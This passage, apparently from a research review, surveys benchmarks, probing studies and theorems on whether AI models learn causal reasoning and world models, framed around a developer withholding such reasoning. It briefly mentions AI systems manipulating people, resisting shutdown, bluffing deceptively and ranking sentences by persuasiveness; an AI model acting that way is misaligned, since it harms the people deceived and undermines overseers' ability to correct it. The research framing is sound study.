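CLadder and CounterBench are close to logic puzzles. *METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 4,145 short prose passages, each with three multiple-choice questions. The questions cover the cause of an event in the passage, the result of a new action, and what would have happened if something in the passage had been different. *METER* includes only causes and effects that leading models could not link without reading the passage, which makes general knowledge less useful. GPT-5 scored 93% on finding causes, 82% on interventions and 72% on counterfactuals. Google's Gemini 3 Pro showed almost the same decline. All three questions concern the same passage, so the decline can't be due to harder passages at the higher levels. The questions themselves may still differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to Pearl's levels.

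*CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents 5,147 cases in fields such as medicine, finance and law. Some describe valid evidence for a causal claim, such as a randomised trial or a lottery. Others contain one of ten traps, including survivorship bias, reverse causation and confounding. Where the evidence is insufficient, a model gets credit for declining to answer only if it identifies the missing information. A general remark that more research is needed gets no credit. For some counterfactual questions, the correct answer is "conditional" because the facts given do not settle them.

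*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026) used 1,360 of these scenarios to measure how often models answer a higher-level question with lower-level reasoning, for example by treating a correlation as the effect of an intervention. It reports rates of 17.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 12.5% for GPT-4 Turbo and 3.7% for GPT-5.2. For nearly every model, this rate and the model's accuracy add up to 100%, so the measure may be little more than an ordinary error rate. The decline is still large, and the test's wording is much more varied than CLadder's.

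### Repairing a broken system

All of these tests give the model a question. In practice, someone investigating why a factory's output has dropped must first work out what to ask. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tests this skill with simulated systems that have gone wrong, including greenhouses, data centres and hospital wards.

In one simulated greenhouse, the irrigation system runs about 12 times a day when the best setting is nearly 26. This causes a hidden nutrient problem, which damages the leaves and reduces the yield. Three treatments relieve the damage without removing the cause. Correcting the irrigation would raise the weekly yield from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre. Canopy temperature and soil moisture are also correlated with yield, but only because both depend on when the crop was planted. The AI agent isn't told any of this. It gets a report on the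 problem and a list of about 25 controls and 26 measurements, and it can run up to 15 experiments, each on up to 400 units.

The program that creates these systems assigns causal roles to the controls at random, so knowing about real greenhouses helps little. An agent succeeds if it recommends a fix that achieves at least 90% of the improvement from the best known fix and explains the mechanism largely correctly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 43% of the systems, its GPT-6.1 Sol in 32%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models (those anyone can download) stayed below 4%. Results vary a lot between runs. Sol's three attempts at the same 54 systems had success rates of 43%, 22% and 31%.

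Chen and colleagues also gave the agents ready-made questions about other simulated systems, such as whether changing one variable would affect another, and let them gather data before answering. Nine of the 17 models scored 96% or higher with at least one agent design, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had repaired almost nothing. GPT-6 Astra, the best at repairs, scored from 62% to 94% on these questions, depending on the software around it.

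The experiment records suggest that the best agents fail less from misjudging causes than from searching poorly and losing track of earlier results. In about 90% of attempts, the two GPT-6 models tested a control that mattered and moved it in the direction that helps. Only about half of their attempts reached a working fix. The rest usually failed because the dose was wrong or a second control was missing. In the standard set-up, agents see only their latest result and their own notes. When Chen and colleagues let Astra see the whole history, its acceptance rate rose from 41% to 56%. No model fixed more than 6% of the systems that had two independent causes. Chen and colleagues caution that it would take further experiments to separate failures of causal reasoning from failures of statistics or search.

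A simple script with no causal model of the greenhouse did surprisingly well. It ranks the controls by their correlation with output, tests the top three in both directions and then adjusts the dose of the best one or two. It found a working fix in 53% of the full set of 540 systems, compared with 37% for Claude Opus 5.5, and nearly matched Astra on the smaller set used for the other models. The script cannot explain its fixes well, and it failed on every system with two independent causes. But a system that is free to experiment can often find out what works by trying things, so withholding its ability to reason about interventions would not take away all the results of that reasoning.

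### Open-ended questions and altered facts

Some counterfactual questions have no single right answer, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become popular. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, collected 220 of these for the benchmark WhatIfBench. An AI judge breaks each answer into a chain of causes and effects and checks whether the text supports each link. It also grades the answer against a list of requirements for that question, such as keeping to the premise and covering the main mechanisms. The final score is the average of the two parts.

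GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1. In answers that scored below 60, every model's most common fault was a missing step between a cause and its supposed effect. Drifting from the premise was also common, occurring in 30% to 39% of these answers for five of the six models and 15% for GPT-5.5.

WhatIfBench's check on causal links tests whether an answer states them clearly, not whether they are true, so a score of 64.6 does not mean that 65% of the answers were right. A model can lose points for leaving an obvious step unstated. GPT-5.4 judged the answers and comes from the same company as the winning model, but its scores agreed fairly well with human ones (a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.94 between humans). The results show that models often give incomplete explanations of hypothetical events, but it is less clear how often they get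 the consequences wrong.

*The Table Says Otherwise* tests the simpler requirement of sticking to a premise that conflicts with what the model already knows. Wang and Liu (2026) copied a database of football transfers and changed some of the facts, such as clubs' countries and players' dates of birth. They asked models 214 matched questions about each version without telling them which one they had.

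GPT-5.4 Mini scored 100% on both the original and the altered copy when a question only required looking up a single fact. On the altered copy, its score fell from 95% to 85% on questions that required combining tables, and from 77% to 58% on questions that also required reasoning about dates or comparing records. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fell only from 95% to 89% on the hardest questions. Wang and Liu found that in many of the cases where an answer changed, the model had begun to justify its answer with real-world facts that contradicted the table.

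This is easier than a counterfactual in Pearl's sense, because the tables state the altered facts and the model does not need to infer what really happened. Wang and Liu tested only small and medium-sized models and did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, so the largest models may do better. Their results suggest that the models they tested can get a counterfactual wrong even when they can follow the procedure, because partway through they use familiar facts in place of the altered ones.

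### What a test score can show

A model may also perform below its ability because of the kind of answer the user seems to want. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested four leading models on six scenarios about companies adopting generative AI. In each, the data showed a correlation but could not establish a cause. The models pointed this out in 92% to 100% of their answers when prompted for academic scrutiny, but in only 7% to 18% when prompted for practical advice based on the same data. After one follow-up message, "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships", the rate for practical advice rose to between 71% and 100%.

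The follow-up is a strong hint about what to say. But an answer counted as cautious only if it identified specific problems, such as reverse causation or the lack of a control group, and a model without the relevant knowledge could hardly do that on request. An evaluator who had seen only the business advice might have concluded that these models could not tell correlation from causation.

Excessive caution can also hide a model's ability. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) used 454 of the CausalT5K cases and found that GPT-5.2 correctly rejected only 20% of invalid counterfactual claims, compared with 75% for the older GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-5.2 answered "conditional" 92% of the time. Chang then added an automatic judge that could not see the correct answers and sent back any response that did not follow from the model's own reasoning. GPT-5.2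 then hedged less and its judgements improved. GPT-3.5 did not improve with the same judge, apparently because it had no coherent reasoning to recover.

Failed tests are therefore weak evidence that a developer has managed to withhold causal reasoning from a model. To give the model every opportunity to succeed, she would need to try different prompts, let it write out its reasoning, provide worked examples and allow repeated attempts. She would also need problems like the hospital's, in which the associational answer is wrong. A model that consistently solves unfamiliar problems of that kind almost certainly has some interventional reasoning. Consistent failure may mean that the model lacks this ability, or only that the developer hasn't yet found a prompt that elicits it.

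Fine-tuning the model on causal problems is a more forceful way to look for hidden ability, but the results can overstate what the model could do beforehand. The small models that Clarke and colleagues trained on CLadder went from near chance to above 94%, which doesn't by itself show that they were already good at causal inference. They may have learned the skill during fine-tuning, or learned only shortcuts. To tell recovered ability from new learning, the developer could fine-tune a comparable model that never had the ability and see whether it improves as quickly. She would also have to test both models on problems from a different source, where shortcuts learned from the training examples would be of little use.

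## Do models trained only to predict build internal models of the world?

Pretraining rewards a language model only for predicting the next word, but this might still give it a world model, meaning information that predicts how its environment changes, including in response to actions. For example, a good way to predict the next move in a chess transcript is to keep track of the board. If prediction alone produces a world model, a developer who wants to withhold causal reasoning can't avoid creating one simply by not training for it. To find out whether it does, researchers have looked inside networks instead of relying on test scores.

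People use the term "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that it covers everything from video generators to learned simulators. Some of these learn only what tends to follow what, while others predict how the environment responds to an action. People often confuse three claims about what a network does. It may represent the current state of its environment, such as where the pieces are on a chessboard. It may also represent how that state changes when somebody acts. And it may use this knowledge to work out what would have happened in a particular case if someone had acted differently. A network could do only the first of these, just as a photograph of a chessboard records the position but not the rules.

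### Probes, edits and Othello

Each layer of a network turns its input into a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a fact from those numbers, such as whether a certain square on a board is empty. If the probe is accurate on new games, the activations carry that information. A powerful probe could compute much of the answer itself, so researchers also try it on an untrained network for comparison.

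Even a perfect probe finds only an association, because a network may carry information that it never uses. Researchers therefore intervene by changing the activations, with the input fixed, until the probe decodes a different state. They then check whether the network's output changes to match.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues gave the first clear demonstration in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on transcripts of Othello, a game in which each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The transcripts list only the squares played, with no mention of colours, captures or the existence of a board.

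One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 112,000 championship games. The first version's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5% for the championship version and 93% for an untrained network. Memorisation can't explain this, because when Li and colleagues removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a network trained on the rest still had an error rate of 0.02% on games it had not seen.

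They then trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, was wrong at least 20% of the time. A slightly more complex probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 26% when the same kind of probe was used on an untrained network.

To test editing, the researchers adjusted the network's activations in 1,000 positions until the probe's output for one chosen square changed. The network's predictions then averaged 0.12 mistakes about which moves were legal on the altered board, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. The edits worked just as well on another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce (0.06 mistakes against 2.59), so the network was not recalling positions from its training.

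Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probe had failed because Othello-GPT records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" or "empty" was right up to 99.6% of the time, and adding the probe's direction to the activations changed the predicted moves as effectively as the earlier method. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

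Othello-GPT's internal model of the board does not explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the board was complete. As the board fills up, each empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so simpler rules may be enough. But editing the internal board still changed the late moves correctly, which suggests the network uses several methods side by side.

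These experiments are strong evidence that a network trained only to predict can represent states and use them. The evidence about how states change is less direct. To track the board correctly, the network has to work out which discs each move flips, and Nanda and colleagues could read those flips from the activations. But neither experiment tested whether the network can also work out the result of a move nobody has made yet.

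The experiments show nothing about counterfactual reasoning. Li and colleagues refer to "counterfactual" boards, but they supplied the counterfactual themselves by editing the model's activations. Othello also involves no chance or hidden information, so to find out what would have happened after a different move, a player only has to replay the game from that point, without abduction.

### The taxi driver's map

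Predicting legal moves can be a very weak test. In a version of Connect Four with columns 1,000 discs high, a move is illegal only if the column is full, so a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board will make a legal move more than 99% of the time. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to argue for tests that cover more than the next move.

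They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each example gives a start, a destination and a list of turns. One network learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes on maps with street lengths altered to imitate traffic, and one from random wandering. Nearly all the turns the networks predicted were legal, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new journeys.

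Vafa and colleagues then took pairs of routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. Any continuation possible after one route is therefore possible after the other. The random-walk network's predictions were consistent with this about half the time, and the other two networks' predictions at most a tenth of the time. Detours exposed the same weakness in the shortest-route network. When random legal turns replaced 10% of its turns, its share of valid journeys fell from 99% to 8%.

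They also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's directions. The result included streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added random errors to correct directions at the network's error rate, and the resulting map was much better. They concluded that the network was very far from recovering the true street map.

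Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map in the same random-walk network. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, they could identify 99.6% of intersections from the network's activations with at least 90% accuracy. They also changed the taxi's represented position to another intersection one turn from the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the network's next turn was correct for the new position, compared with 8% when the edit used random intersections.

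They tested for streets as well as places. They inserted an intersection into the activations, gave the network a turn to make, and checked which intersection became more active. The correct neighbour ranked first for 77% of streets and in the top five for 93%. This is much more direct evidence than Othello provides that a network can represent how actions change states. The network also has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, which encodes the direction of the destination. With it disabled, the taxi still made legal turns but could rarely reach distant destinations.

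The network loses its place because it packs thousands of intersections into a small part of its activations, where their codes overlap. On long journeys that are still far from the destination, the signal for the current position weakens, and the signal for a wrong intersection can become stronger. Such situations make up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the positions in the map-drawing test. The errors therefore depend on the situation, whereas the comparison with randomly corrupted directions relied on the errors being random. Strengthening the signal for the correct position during the drive raised success on a severe detour test from 63% to 72%, so losing its place explains only part of the failure.

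The other two networks are a different matter:

| Training routes | Valid journeys | Valid journeys with 10% random turns | Intersections identified | Streets identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 8% | 13% | 24% |
| Shortest, altered street lengths | 96% | 3% | 17% | 12% |
| Random | 99% | 100% | 99.6% | 89% |

The first two columns of results come from Vafa and colleagues and the last two from Beckmann and colleagues. The original conclusion holds up well for the networks trained on shortest routes, which give excellent directions but have a poor internal map of the streets. The navigation study found a similar contrast in Othello, where a network trained on random games kept playing legally after forced moves, while one trained on championship games failed at once. Experts leave most possible actions untried, so a network can predict what experts do without learning what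 the untried actions would do. However, the random-walk network also had far more examples, which may explain some of its advantage over the one trained on shortest routes.

### Kepler or Newton?

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses. This predicted where a planet would be but did not explain why. Isaac Newton's law of gravity explained why, and it also applies to cases the ellipses don't cover, such as a planet knocked off course. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines which kind of knowledge a predictive network acquires.

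They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation that predictions account for) above 0.9999. Then they fine-tuned it on small sets of new problems whose answers depended on the planets' masses, positions and velocities. A network that represented solar systems in terms of those quantities should generalise from a few examples in the way Newton's laws imply. This network's predictions were often similar for very different physical states, and different for similar ones.

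They also fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force, which should be proportional to the product of the two masses and fall with the square of the distance between them. They then used a program that searches for formulas to fit the network's predictions, and it found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. Three of the five formulas did not include distance. The same procedure found Newton's law every time when given the true masses and positions.

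A planet's path depends very little on its own mass, while the force on it is proportional to that mass. A network given only positions may therefore have had little basis for estimating the size of the force. But that would not explain formulas that leave out distance.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame how the data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated code, so the network had to learn which bins were near each other, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used a simpler set of orbits, supplied positions as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up.

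What the network learned then depended on how many earlier positions it was given. With 100, probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) and the gravitational force less well (about 0.9). With only the last two, probes recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). Two positions are enough for Newton's method, because they give the planet's location and velocity.

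The network with the longer view also made more accurate predictions, since an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. So better prediction does not always bring a better model of causes. Here the developer got the less causal model by making the task easier to solve without modelling causes. These results rest on probes alone, though. Liu and colleagues did not edit the network's representation of force to see whether its predictions changed to match.

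More data might not help either. *CausalNTP* (Arpit, 2026) reports that ordinary next-word training does not teach a network to rely only on the causally relevant parts of the preceding text, however large the network or dataset. Arpit's modified training method did teach this, and the resulting networks worked in unfamiliar conditions where ordinarily trained networks failed. A network that also relies on coincidences may still have learned the real causes, but its predictions will get worse when those coincidences no longer hold.

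### Answering counterfactual questions

The best evidence that prediction can lead to counterfactual reasoning comes from a study that used an artificial language. In *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025) generated 59,049 small causal models, each with four variables, and trained a network to predict text about them. Some of the text gave noisy results of experiments on one of the causal models, and the rest gave counterfactual questions with their answers.

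Suppose one rule is that V2 equals V1 plus some background noise. If V1 was 1 and V2 was 1.3, the noise must have been 0.3. If V1 had been −2, V2 would have been −1.7. To work out such a counterfactual, the network needs both the rule and the procedure of abduction, action and prediction.

For 1,000 of the causal models, the network's training data contained only experimental results and no counterfactual questions. The network answered counterfactual questions about these models as accurately as about the others, with an average error of 0.016, compared with 2.24 for always guessing the average answer. Butkus and Kriegeskorte point out that the network must have combined a causal structure learned from experiments with a method of inference learned from the other models.

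Linear probes could partly read the causal rules from the network's activations. At the best layers, they identified whether one variable raised, lowered or did not affect another with 65% to 77% accuracy, depending on the pair of variables, compared with 33% by chance. In one example, Butkus and Kriegeskorte edited the activations to add an effect of one variable on another, and the network's answers changed to the ones they had calculated for the altered causal model.

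This result is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem because the training text included experiments and worked counterfactuals. It is evidence against Fokoué's view that next-word prediction confines a network to associations. It also means that deleting counterfactual statements about one subject won't stop a network from reasoning counterfactually about that subject if the network can learn the procedure from other examples. The experiment does not show that a network would invent the procedure without any examples. The causal models were also tiny and all had the same simple mathematical form.

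### Language models and agents

It is harder to find out what large language models represent, because nobody can write down the complete state of the world that their training text describes. Researchers therefore use simple stories whose full state they know. They tell a model which objects are in which boxes, move some of them, and ask what a box now contains. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) finds that models with fewer than a billion parameters, small by current standards, can do this.

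But a model can answer correctly without updating a representation of the whole scene after every event. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) concludes that the models it examined tend to gather the relevant events when they have to give an answer about a particular box. Pretraining may do little to reward keeping track of boxes that nobody asks about. Researchers looking for a complete, continuously updated world model could therefore find none in a system that still predicts the effects of the actions it reads about.

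A model may also represent something but not use it until a prompt leads it to do so. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) counts a representation as a world model only if researchers can read it from the activations and it affects the model's predictions. The model's task is to infer the layout of a hidden network of connected points and then make a certain move within it. As the title indicates, a few worked examples can lead a model to use a layout it has already represented.

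Agents that learn from rewards can develop something closer to planning. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place. "Model-free" means that its designers gave it no model of the game to plan with. Probes revealed internal plans that the agent refined before acting, and the study edited these plans to test their role. Because the agent was trained to act, the result isn't evidence about models trained only to predict. But it shows that an agent can develop a world model even when its designers don't build one in.

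### What an edit can prove

Richens, Abel and colleagues warn in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that editing tests risk circular reasoning. A network passes such a test if it behaves sensibly when researchers change the state it represents. But Richens and Everitt argue, in a theorem that the next section examines, that behaving well under a wide range of changes may itself require a causal model. Researchers who assume that the network will respond consistently to edits are therefore assuming much of what they want to prove.

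The warning applies most strongly to assumptions about how a network will respond. Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT would choose moves to suit an altered board instead of assuming it would, and the test could have failed. The comparison with random edits in the taxi experiment was also a test that could have failed. Successful edits also locate the information that controls the behaviour, which researchers can't do by watching the behaviour alone. But the researchers decide what to look for, and they usually try several layers and strengths of edit before choosing the most effective. A successful edit therefore shows that a network can use a certain representation, but not that its ordinary behaviour always depends on it.

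Richens and colleagues also distinguish a representation of states, which the Othello probes recover, from a model that predicts the next state after each action. Their method infers a predictive model from an agent's choices between goals, without access to the agent's activations, but it does not show whether the agent uses that model to plan.

A developer who wants to confirm that a network has no world model can learn much less from failed probes and edits than from successful ones, because she may have looked in the wrong layer or for the wrong thing. Someone who tested Othello-GPT only with linear probes for black and white would have found little sign of a board, although the network represented nearly every square correctly as "mine", "yours" or "empty".

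## Does competence require a causal model of the world?

Several theorems, most of them proved since 2024, show that some kinds of competence require a causal model of the world. They derive what an agent must know from how well it performs, so they apply however its developers built or trained it. They limit how far developers can rely on a view the roboticist Rodney Brooks defended in 1991. He argued that the world is its own best model, so a robot that keeps sensing and reacting can behave intelligently without any internal picture of its surroundings. If that held for every kind of competence, a developer could leave out the causal model and keep the competence.

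The oldest result of this kind is the good regulator theorem, which Conant and Ashby published in 1970. It shows that, under several strong assumptions, a controller that keeps its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state with a fixed action. Conant and Ashby counted the list of responses as a model. People often cite the theorem as proof that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of that system, but Richens and colleagues point out in *General agents contain world models* that it proves much less. The list could contain the same action for every state, so a heater that is always on would count as having a model if heating were the best response to every temperature.

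The newer theorems avoid this by requiring success in situations where no single response always works.

### Adapting to changed conditions

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that observes some facts, makes a decision and receives a payoff. Its regret is how far its average payoff falls short of the best possible. Then conditions change, which researchers call a distributional shift. In one of their examples, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have already had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't practise on these patients first.

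They treat such shifts as interventions, which may fix a variable at one value, swap its values around, or apply one of several such changes at random. If an agent has low regret under every shift of this kind, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects the payoff, including causes the agent never observes. With zero regret the reconstruction is exact, and for small regret the errors grow in proportion to it. The converse is also true, because an agent with an accurate causal model can work out good decisions under all these shifts.

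The proof works by finding the point where the agent's best decision switches. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, give an example with two unnamed variables, which could be a valve and a water tank. The agent bets on whether the tank will be dry or flooded, and wins a point if it is right. When the valve is closed, the tank stays dry 70% of the time. An observer who doesn't know this figure can work it out from the agent's bets. She tells the agent that with probability q somebody will close the valve, and that otherwise somebody will flood the tank directly. The tank will then be dry with probability 0.7q, so a perfect agent bets on "dry" only when 0.7q is more than a half. She varies q and finds that the bet switches at 5/7, then divides a half by 5/7 to get 0.7.

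She then does the same with the valve forced open, this time mixing in the chance that somebody drains the tank. The bet switches at 5/9, so the tank floods 90% of the time when the valve is forced open. Since forcing the valve open or closed changes the odds, the valve must affect the tank. If the water affected the valve instead, forcing the valve would have made no difference to the tank. By the causal hierarchy theorem, passive records of valves and tanks could not in general have shown which affects which.

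An imperfect agent's bets reveal the probability less precisely. If its regret can be as high as 0.05 points, its bet might switch anywhere between q = 0.68 and q = 0.75, and the observer can only infer that the probability is between about 0.67 and 0.74.

She can also work backwards from the tank to the valve, and from the valve to whatever controls it. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains the theorem informally by tracing causes backwards from an agent's payoff. To keep that payoff high through all sorts of disturbances, the agent has to account for the payoff's causes, then their causes, and so on.

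The theorem requires that no single decision be best in all circumstances, which excludes the jammed heater. It also covers only "almost all" environments, because in a few finely balanced ones a variable can matter without ever changing the best decision, for example by changing how widely payoffs vary but not their average.

A more important restriction is that the agent must adapt without practice. A system free to experiment in the new conditions can start without a causal model and learn which responses work, as the simple script did with the broken greenhouses. The doctor can't, because that would mean giving patients random treatments and watching what happened.

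The theorem also implies that if the training data is not enough to determine which variables cause which, no method of learning from that data can produce an agent that adapts to every shift. A developer could choose such data to prevent an agent from learning a causal model, but the agent would then be unable to adapt to every shift.

### Decisions that change the world

Richens and Everitt assumed that the agent's decision does not affect any part of the environment that matters to its payoff. This holds for a weather forecaster but not for a robot moving through a factory. Ceriscioli (2026) notes in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* that this restricts the theorem to a very limited set of tasks. The assumption also excludes the systems that safety researchers worry about most, since an AI can only manipulate people or resist shutdown if its actions affect its environment.

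Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proved that the result holds without this assumption. One of their examples is an AI that controls a lawn sprinkler. Its input is the month, which affects the chance of rain. Its payoff is higher if the grass is wet and lower if it uses the sprinkler. Its decision therefore affects its payoff partly through the environment, by wetting the grass. To do well under every shift, including an unusually dry spring, the AI must encode how these variables are related.

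The extension also has demanding conditions. In the workshop version of Ceriscioli and Mohan's work, the observer must know the full list of variables and the payoff function, and be able to learn the agent's best decision under every possible mixture of interventions. The observer must also already know how the variables that the decision directly affects respond to it. In the sprinkler example, the observer would need to know beforehand how rain and sprinkling together wet the grass, and could then work out how likely rain is in each month. So this procedure does not extract what the agent knows about the direct effects of its own actions, which is the knowledge a developer would most want to withhold.

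### Succeeding at many goals

Richens and colleagues' 2025 theorem is about that knowledge. They keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. Let P be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state.

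Goals are made of sub-goals in sequence, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or else finding an engineer. The goal depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent's failure rate, δ, measures its shortfall from perfection, so that an agent with δ = 0.1 succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent would. If this holds for every goal of depth up to n, an observer can calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability from the agent's choices, with

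|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

Here is the largest possible error for some values of P, n and δ:

| Goal depth | P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 | P = 0.5, δ = 0.9 | P = 0.01, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.047 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.015 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.005 |

The middle column describes an agent that may succeed only a tenth as often as it could. Even this agent must encode fairly accurate probabilities if it maintains that success rate on very long goals. In the last column, the possible error for a one-in-a-hundred event at depth 101 is larger than the event's probability, so the agent might behave as if the event never happened. Competence therefore requires an agent to know about common consequences at much shorter goal depths than rare ones.

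The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a door opens on 70% of attempts, and an observer asks a robot to try it ten times. The robot must first commit to either "at most r openings" or "more than r openings", and it succeeds if it is right. A perfect robot chooses "more than r" for every r up to 6, because the door will probably open at least seven times. At r = 7 it switches to "at most r". The observer can infer from this switch that the door's probability of opening is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 attempts, the observer could narrow the range to between about 0.69 and 0.70. The proof only requires the agent to be good at a small set of simple goals like these.

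Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour of widely varying lengths. At every goal depth, each agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about what the agent had learned. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. This error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the theorem's bound does, where n is the depth of goals the agents had learned to handle. Good average performance seems to have been enough for the procedure to work, at least in an environment this small.

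Succeeding at many goals in a fixed environment requires less causal knowledge than adapting to a changing one. Suppose a switch turns on a lamp and a fan at the same moment. An agent can plan perfectly without knowing whether the lamp gets its power through the fan or the fan through the lamp. It needs that knowledge only if somebody might disconnect one of them. Richens and colleagues suggest that there may be a version of Pearl's hierarchy for agents, in which different abilities require different amounts of causal knowledge.

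### The myopic exception

The bound is useless when the goal depth is 1, because n − 1 is then zero. A second theorem shows that no procedure can extract any transition probability from the choices of a myopic agent, which optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action, even if the agent does this perfectly. The only guarantee is that the error is at most 1, which is true of any guess.

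Suppose a red button lights a lamp 60% of the time and a blue button 50%. Asked to light the lamp, a myopic agent presses red. It would do the same if the figures were 99% and 2%, because it only has to know which button is better. An agent that must choose between "red lights the lamp at most 55 times in 100" and "more than 55 times" needs a better estimate of how often red works.

Myopic agents are the clearest opening the theorems leave for withholding causal reasoning, but the opening is narrow. Knowing that red works better than blue is already crude interventional knowledge. A myopic chatbot could rank sentences by how well they persuade without knowing how likely each one is to work. The theorem also shows only that a myopic agent doesn't need a model of its environment, so it may still have one.

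### Interventions without counterfactuals

No one could verify that an agent has a low failure rate on every goal, and real agents probably don't. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires only that its regret be low on average over the either-or bets, and allows it to choose partly at random. The central step is a formula for what a wrong bet costs. Suppose one side of a bet wins with probability ½ + m and the other side with probability ½ − m. If the agent picks the worse side with probability w, then

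regret = w × 4m / (1 + 2m),

where regret is the shortfall as a share of the best possible success rate. If the better side wins 80% of the time, m is 0.3 and the fraction is 0.75. An agent with a regret of 0.03 on this bet picks the worse side only 4% of the time. Wrong choices cost little when a bet is nearly even, but they are expensive when there is a clear favourite. Low average regret therefore means that the agent usually picks the favourite, and its choices across many bets reveal the probabilities approximately.

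These probabilities are interventional, provided that the agent's choice of an action amounts to setting it from outside. Nayebi also proved that even perfect performance on all these bets generally does not determine the answers to counterfactual questions. For example, 70% of patients given the hospital drug recover, compared with 60% of untreated patients. An agent that knew these two figures could place every bet perfectly, but it would bet the same way whether the drug harmed nobody or 30% of patients.

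Deterministic environments, such as Othello and much ordinary software, are an exception. Knowing their transitions means knowing their rules, and anyone who knows the rules can replay events with a different action.

Where chance matters, then, this kind of competence requires interventional knowledge but not counterfactual knowledge. Unfortunately, a developer concerned about safety has less reason to withhold counterfactual knowledge than interventional knowledge. Bluffing in the war game required only interventional reasoning, whereas choosing the less harmful of two equally effective treatments required counterfactual reasoning. Withholding only counterfactual reasoning could therefore remove that kind of caution from an AI while leaving its capacity for deception.

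### Random choices and hidden facts

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that acting partly at random doesn't let an agent get by with less knowledge if its failure rate is below one half. Above one half it does, because exactly one side of each either-or goal will come true. An agent that picks a side by coin toss therefore achieves at least half the best possible success rate while knowing nothing. The guarantee is somewhat weaker for agents that act partly at random. With P = 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and a goal depth of 201, the largest possible error is about 0.08, compared with 0.05 for an agent that never randomises.

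Cifuentes also found much simpler goals that reveal the same information. With the earlier door that opens on 70% of attempts, a perfect agent would rather bet that it opens three times in a row (34%) than that it fails to open on a single attempt (30%). But it would rather bet on that single failure than on four openings in a row (24%). From these two choices alone, we can infer that the door's probability of opening is between 0.68 and 0.72.

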